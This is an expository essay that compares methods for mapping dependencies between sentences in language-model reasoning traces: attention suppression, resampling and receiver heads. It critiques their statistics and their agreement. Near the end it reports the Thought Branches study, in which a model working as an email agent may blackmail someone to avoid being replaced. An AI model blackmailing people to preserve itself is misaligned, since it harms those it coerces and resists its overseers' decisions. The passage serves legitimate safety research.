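Nathan Hu's interactive web page, *LLM Reasoning Analysis*, colours the sentences of a trace according to dependencies measured by KL divergence. In red mode the colour shows how much a sentence depends on earlier text, and in blue mode how much it affects later text. A slider sets the minimum number of sentences between the two ends of a link. At 0 the page includes links between adjacent sentences, and at 3 it leaves out the closest pairs. A setting of 20 would remove only one of the five hexadecimal links, the one from sentence 32 to sentence 46.

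The viewer can also choose between a sentence's strongest link and the sum of its links. The choice matters when distinguishing sequential from diffuse reasoning, because a sentence that draws weakly on twenty others can have a large sum but no strong link.

By default, *LLM Reasoning Analysis* converts the effects on each sentence to percentages that add up to 100. This shows which earlier sentence matters most to a given one, but it discards the size of the effects. If hiding two earlier sentences produces divergences of 0.006 and 0.004, the display gives 60% and 40%, as it would for 0.6 and 0.4. A sentence that hardly depends on anything can therefore appear to have a strong dependency. Percentages also tend to shrink as a trace goes on, because they are divided among more earlier sentences. The average is 20% for sentence 5, which has five possible sources, and 1.4% for sentence 70, which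 has seventy.

Bogdan and colleagues built a website that draws each reasoning trace as a graph. Larger nodes mark more important sentences, and dashed grey lines connect sentences that affect one another. Hovering over a node shows the sentence's details and the alternative continuations from that point.

The graph on the website uses measures from resampling, not the suppression matrix, so it may not contain the five arrows from the case study. In the resampling measure, a link means that writing one sentence changed the probability that a sentence like the later one would appear. In a problem about page numbers, for example, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back through its steps. Resampling links can also be negative, when one sentence makes another less likely, whereas an entry in the suppression matrix doesn't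 distinguish between positive and negative effects.

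## How the maps compare with resampling and receiver heads

A dependency map is hard to check because nobody knows the true dependencies in a trace. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared their suppression matrices with results from their other two methods on the same 20 traces. The figures below come from the versions of the paper they posted in summer 2025.

### Resampling

To resample a trace, a researcher cuts it off at some point and has the model continue from there to a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence, and they call each continuation a rollout. For sentence i, they compare two sets of rollouts. In one, the model continues from text that ends with sentence i. In the other, the text stops just before sentence i, so the model writes a replacement, Tᵢ, and continues from there. If the two sets lead to different answers, sentence i affected the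 answer.

Many replacements mean the same as the original, especially in the middle of a calculation, so the researchers filter them out. They convert each sentence to an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A replacement passes the filter if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. This is the median for originals and their replacements, so about half of all replacements pass. The importance of sentence i for the final answer A is then

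I(i) = D( p(A | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) )

where Sᵢ is the original sentence and D is the KL divergence.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the original sentence leads to the right one 90% of the time. Half of the replacements mean the same as the original and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. Without the filter, the replacements average 60%, and the divergence is 0.31. The filter removes the replacements that mean the same, so the remaining 30% is compared with the original's 90%, and the divergence rises to 1.03.

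The filter sometimes leaves very few rollouts, and according to the paper, estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. This affects calculations more than plans or expressions of doubt, because resampling a calculation less often produces a sentence with a different meaning. But small samples usually inflate an estimated divergence, so they probably don't explain why calculations score low.

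Resampling also gives a matrix of links between sentences:

L(i → j) = P(a sentence like Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ) − P(a sentence like Sⱼ appears | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ)

A sentence like Sⱼ counts as appearing in a rollout if the closest match there has a similarity of at least 0.8. The published pseudocode for this matrix leaves out the filter on replacements, an omission that would make some links look weaker than they would under the formula.

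One of the problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. When the model plans to count the 4s in the units place, the sentence "Starting with the 4's." becomes 39 percentage points more likely. After the model adds up the 4s and gets 187, it is 22 points less likely to recheck the hundreds place. The paper also highlights links as small as 6 points. With 100 rollouts in each set and a probability near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 6-point link could easily be chance.

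Wei and colleagues write that resampling does not attribute one unit of a trace to another. This overlooks the sentence-to-sentence matrix, although they are right that it is less specific than their own method. The matrix tracks whether a similar sentence appears anywhere in the continuation, and a phrase like "That seems correct" could appear in many places for many reasons.

### Receiver heads

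To find receiver heads, which concentrate on a few sentences, Bogdan and colleagues average each head's attention weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. For each sentence, they then average the attention it receives from later sentences at least four places on. This gives every head one score per sentence, and they measure how uneven the scores are with a statistic called kurtosis:

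K = (1/M) Σₖ [(aₖ − ā) / s]⁴

Here aₖ is the score of sentence k, ā is the mean score, s is the standard deviation and M is the number of sentences. The fourth power makes the result depend heavily on extreme values. In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that gives one sentence a high score and all the others the same low score has a kurtosis of 98. If five sentences share the high score, the kurtosis is 18, and if fifty do, it is 1. The researchers average each head's kurtosis over the traces and select the heads with the highest values (16, 32 or 64, depending on the analysis). They then score each sentence by the attention it gets from those heads.

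The same heads tend to stand out on different problems. Kurtosis values from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with values from the other half. The top 16 heads also attend to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads correlate at 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to attention heads in general.

Attention weights don't show that a model uses what it attends to, so Bogdan and colleagues switched off attention heads while the model solved 32 problems. Its normal accuracy on these problems was 64.1%. Switching off 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 27.7%, while switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37.3%, a significant difference (p = 0.02). With 256 heads, the two figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. Switching off 128 heads of either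 kind had no significant effect. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the evidence depends on disabling over a quarter of the model's heads.

### The turning point in the hexadecimal trace

In the hexadecimal trace, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The paper lists five replacements the model wrote there, and two led to the correct answer. One of these, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", is so close to the original that the filter would probably remove it.

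One of the three unsuccessful replacements gives the first digit, 6, as 0110 in binary, and the model still got the answer wrong with the leading zero written out. Sentence 13 may have helped because converting to decimal gives the correct count whether or not the model accounts for that zero.

None of the five arrows from the suppression matrix starts or ends at sentence 13. Resampling lets the model take a different route at that sentence, while suppression hides the sentence after the model has already taken the decimal route. Hiding it removes little information, because sentence 15 repeats the plan, beginning "So, to convert 66666₁₆ to decimal", and the calculation that follows would make the plan fairly obvious anyway.

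The opposite happens with sentence 12, in which the model decides to check its answer. Two of the five arrows start there, but resampling gives no sign that the sentence improved the model's chances, since the share of correct rollouts was still falling at that point. Later text can therefore refer back to a sentence that didn't change the outcome.

Receiver heads pick out sentences that begin a calculation or state an important conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues used these sentences to divide the trace into stages, such as setting up the decimal conversion (sentences 13 to 19), carrying it out (20 to 33) and finding the number of bits (34 to 41). A sentence's score is the average attention it gets from later text, so a high score doesn't show which later sentences depend on it. The suppression matrix adds those links. The researchers report that many of the linked sentences also get high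 attention from receiver heads, but they don't compare this overlap with what chance would produce.

### How closely the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation (ρ), which compares rankings. It is 1 if two methods put everything in the same order and averages 0 if their orders are unrelated. They calculated ρ for each trace and averaged the results.

| Comparison | What they ranked | Mean ρ | 95% confidence interval |
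|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling | All pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | Sentences, by effect on later text | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | Sentences, by effect on later text | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The correlation between suppression and resampling over all pairs was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. If the two matrices were unrelated and the traces independent, 19 or more positive correlations would occur about twice in 100,000 attempts. The traces come in pairs from ten problems, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation. The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 traces.

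The paper calls the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial because the methods measure partly different kinds of influence (direct and total effects) and because resampling contains random noise. Both are fair points. If half of the variation in the resampling matrix were noise, a correlation of 0.20 would be about 0.28 without it. The researchers could estimate the noise by splitting the 100 rollouts into two groups of 50 and comparing the resulting matrices.

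A difference in sign might also lower the figure. A sentence that strongly discourages a later one could rank near the top of the suppression matrix but at the bottom of the resampling matrix, where its link is negative. The paper specifies absolute values for the comparison between receiver heads and resampling, but not for the comparison between suppression and resampling.

Even with these allowances, the agreement is too weak to confirm individual links. If the relationship is roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.20 means that resampling would rank two links in the same order as suppression about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.34, this rises to about 62%, compared with 50% by chance. Correlations of this size are good evidence that the two matrices have something in common, but they are very little help in determining whether sentence 66 depends on sentence 12.

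### Whether nearness explains the agreement

The two matrices might agree largely because both give high scores to neighbouring sentences. Hiding a sentence usually has its greatest effect on the text just after it. Replacing a sentence probably does too, since the next few sentences tend to continue its thought. If each matrix had a correlation of −0.45 with distance and there were no other connection between them, they would correlate at about 0.20.

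The figure of 0.34 is harder to explain this way because it covers only distances of one to four sentences, though adjacent pairs could still stand out from the rest. Pairs this close are also a small minority, about 570 of the 10,300 in a trace of average length. All five arrows in the hexadecimal case study span at least 14 sentences, so the case study uses none of the close links on which the methods agree most.

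Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would remove this problem. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a study of how models reason about an opponent in repeated games, corrects for distance when it uses suppression. It divides the effect of one sentence on another by the average effect for all pairs at the same distance in the same round of the game, and counts the two sentences as dependent only if the result is at least eight.

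The correction is sensible, but the cutoff is strict for distant sentences because few pairs are that far apart. When fewer than eight pairs share a distance, none can reach eight times their average, so the longest links can never qualify. In the hexadecimal trace, 20 pairs are as far apart as sentences 12 and 66, so the link between those two could pass only if its effect made up at least 40% of the total for all 20.

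Distance can also affect scores for whole sentences. A sentence near the end of a trace has only nearby text after it, which tends to raise both its average attention and its average suppression effect. Bogdan and colleagues discuss this for receiver heads and note an opposing effect, which is that later sentences share attention with more earlier ones. They excluded the nearest sentences when calculating the scores and found no evidence in exploratory checks that position invalidated their findings, but they still list it as a limitation of the receiver-head analysis.

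In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested suppression against a different standard, the structure a reader finds in the text. Their scheme labels the connections between steps with 14 relations, such as drawing an inference, carrying out a plan or verifying an earlier result. Two people independently labelled each of 31 traces and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for the connections). Language models then labelled 1,260 more traces.

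Links from suppression matched the labelled connections better than random links did, but no better than linking each step to its nearest steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependencies measured inside a model do not reflect the structure of the text.

This result counts against reading a suppression map as an outline of the argument, which is how the hexadecimal case study presents it. It doesn't prove that the suppression links are wrong, because a model might use earlier text in ways no reader would guess, and finding such uses is one reason to look inside it. Linking the nearest steps is also a demanding comparison, because most steps in an argument follow from something close by. Repeating the test with a correction for distance would show whether the longer links contain information beyond nearness.

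### Which kinds of sentence each method favours

Resampling directly supports the claim that thought anchors tend to be plans and changes of approach. Planning and uncertainty sentences had a larger effect on the final answer than fact-retrieval or calculation sentences in both the main model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Receiver-head scores are high for the same two categories, but also for self-checking, which scored low under resampling. One explanation is that a check usually confirms what the model already had, so replacing it rarely changes the answer, while later text may still refer back to it. In the Llama model, the differences between categories were smaller, though still statistically significant. The researchers used the top 64 heads there instead of the top 16 because this made the differences more pronounced, so the effect size for that model is probably somewhat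 inflated.

For suppression, the summer 2025 versions of the paper contain no comparison by category. The Llama results don't provide one either, because the researchers used suppression mainly for the case study and did not do a second one. The only remaining evidence is the five arrows, which start from an expression of uncertainty (sentence 12), a calculation (32) and a statement of a result (43). None of these is a plan. Three sentences can't settle whether suppression favours the same categories as the other methods, but they offer little support for the idea. The researchers had already computed suppression matrices for all 20 traces, so they could have tested it by averaging the effects for each category.

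### What later researchers adopted

Macar and colleagues based *Thought Branches* on resampling. In one case study, a model working as a company's email agent may blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and they tested whether the model's statements about its own survival drove that decision. Replacing such a statement once is a poor test, since the model may make the same point again a few sentences later. So they measured a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they had to replace its content before it stayed out of the trace, and then estimated its effect with that content absent throughout. The statements about survival had little effect on the decision to blackmail. Attention suppression couldn't have answered this question, because it never lets the model make a different decision.

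Receiver heads suit work that needs to score every sentence with little compute, since the attention weights come from an ordinary run of the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses them for antidistillation, altering a model's published reasoning so that competitors can't easily train their own models on it. It scores sentences by the attention they receive through high-kurtosis heads and treats the top ones as anchors. It then changes these anchors in the hope of disrupting the structure a student model could learn from, while leaving most of the content and the final answer intact. Receiver-head scores have a correlation of 0.22 with resampling, which suggests that many of the selected sentences are not the ones that most influence the original model's later reasoning, though they might still matter to a student.

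Researchers have used attention suppression when they needed to score the parts of one fixed text, as in the studies of repeated games and Dalton's work on addition. *OBC-Prune* applies it to both correct and incorrect traces and splits them at paragraph breaks, so its "sentences" can be longer than those in the original maps. Because *OBC-Prune* gives each sentence a single weight, it doesn't depend on any particular link between sentences being right.
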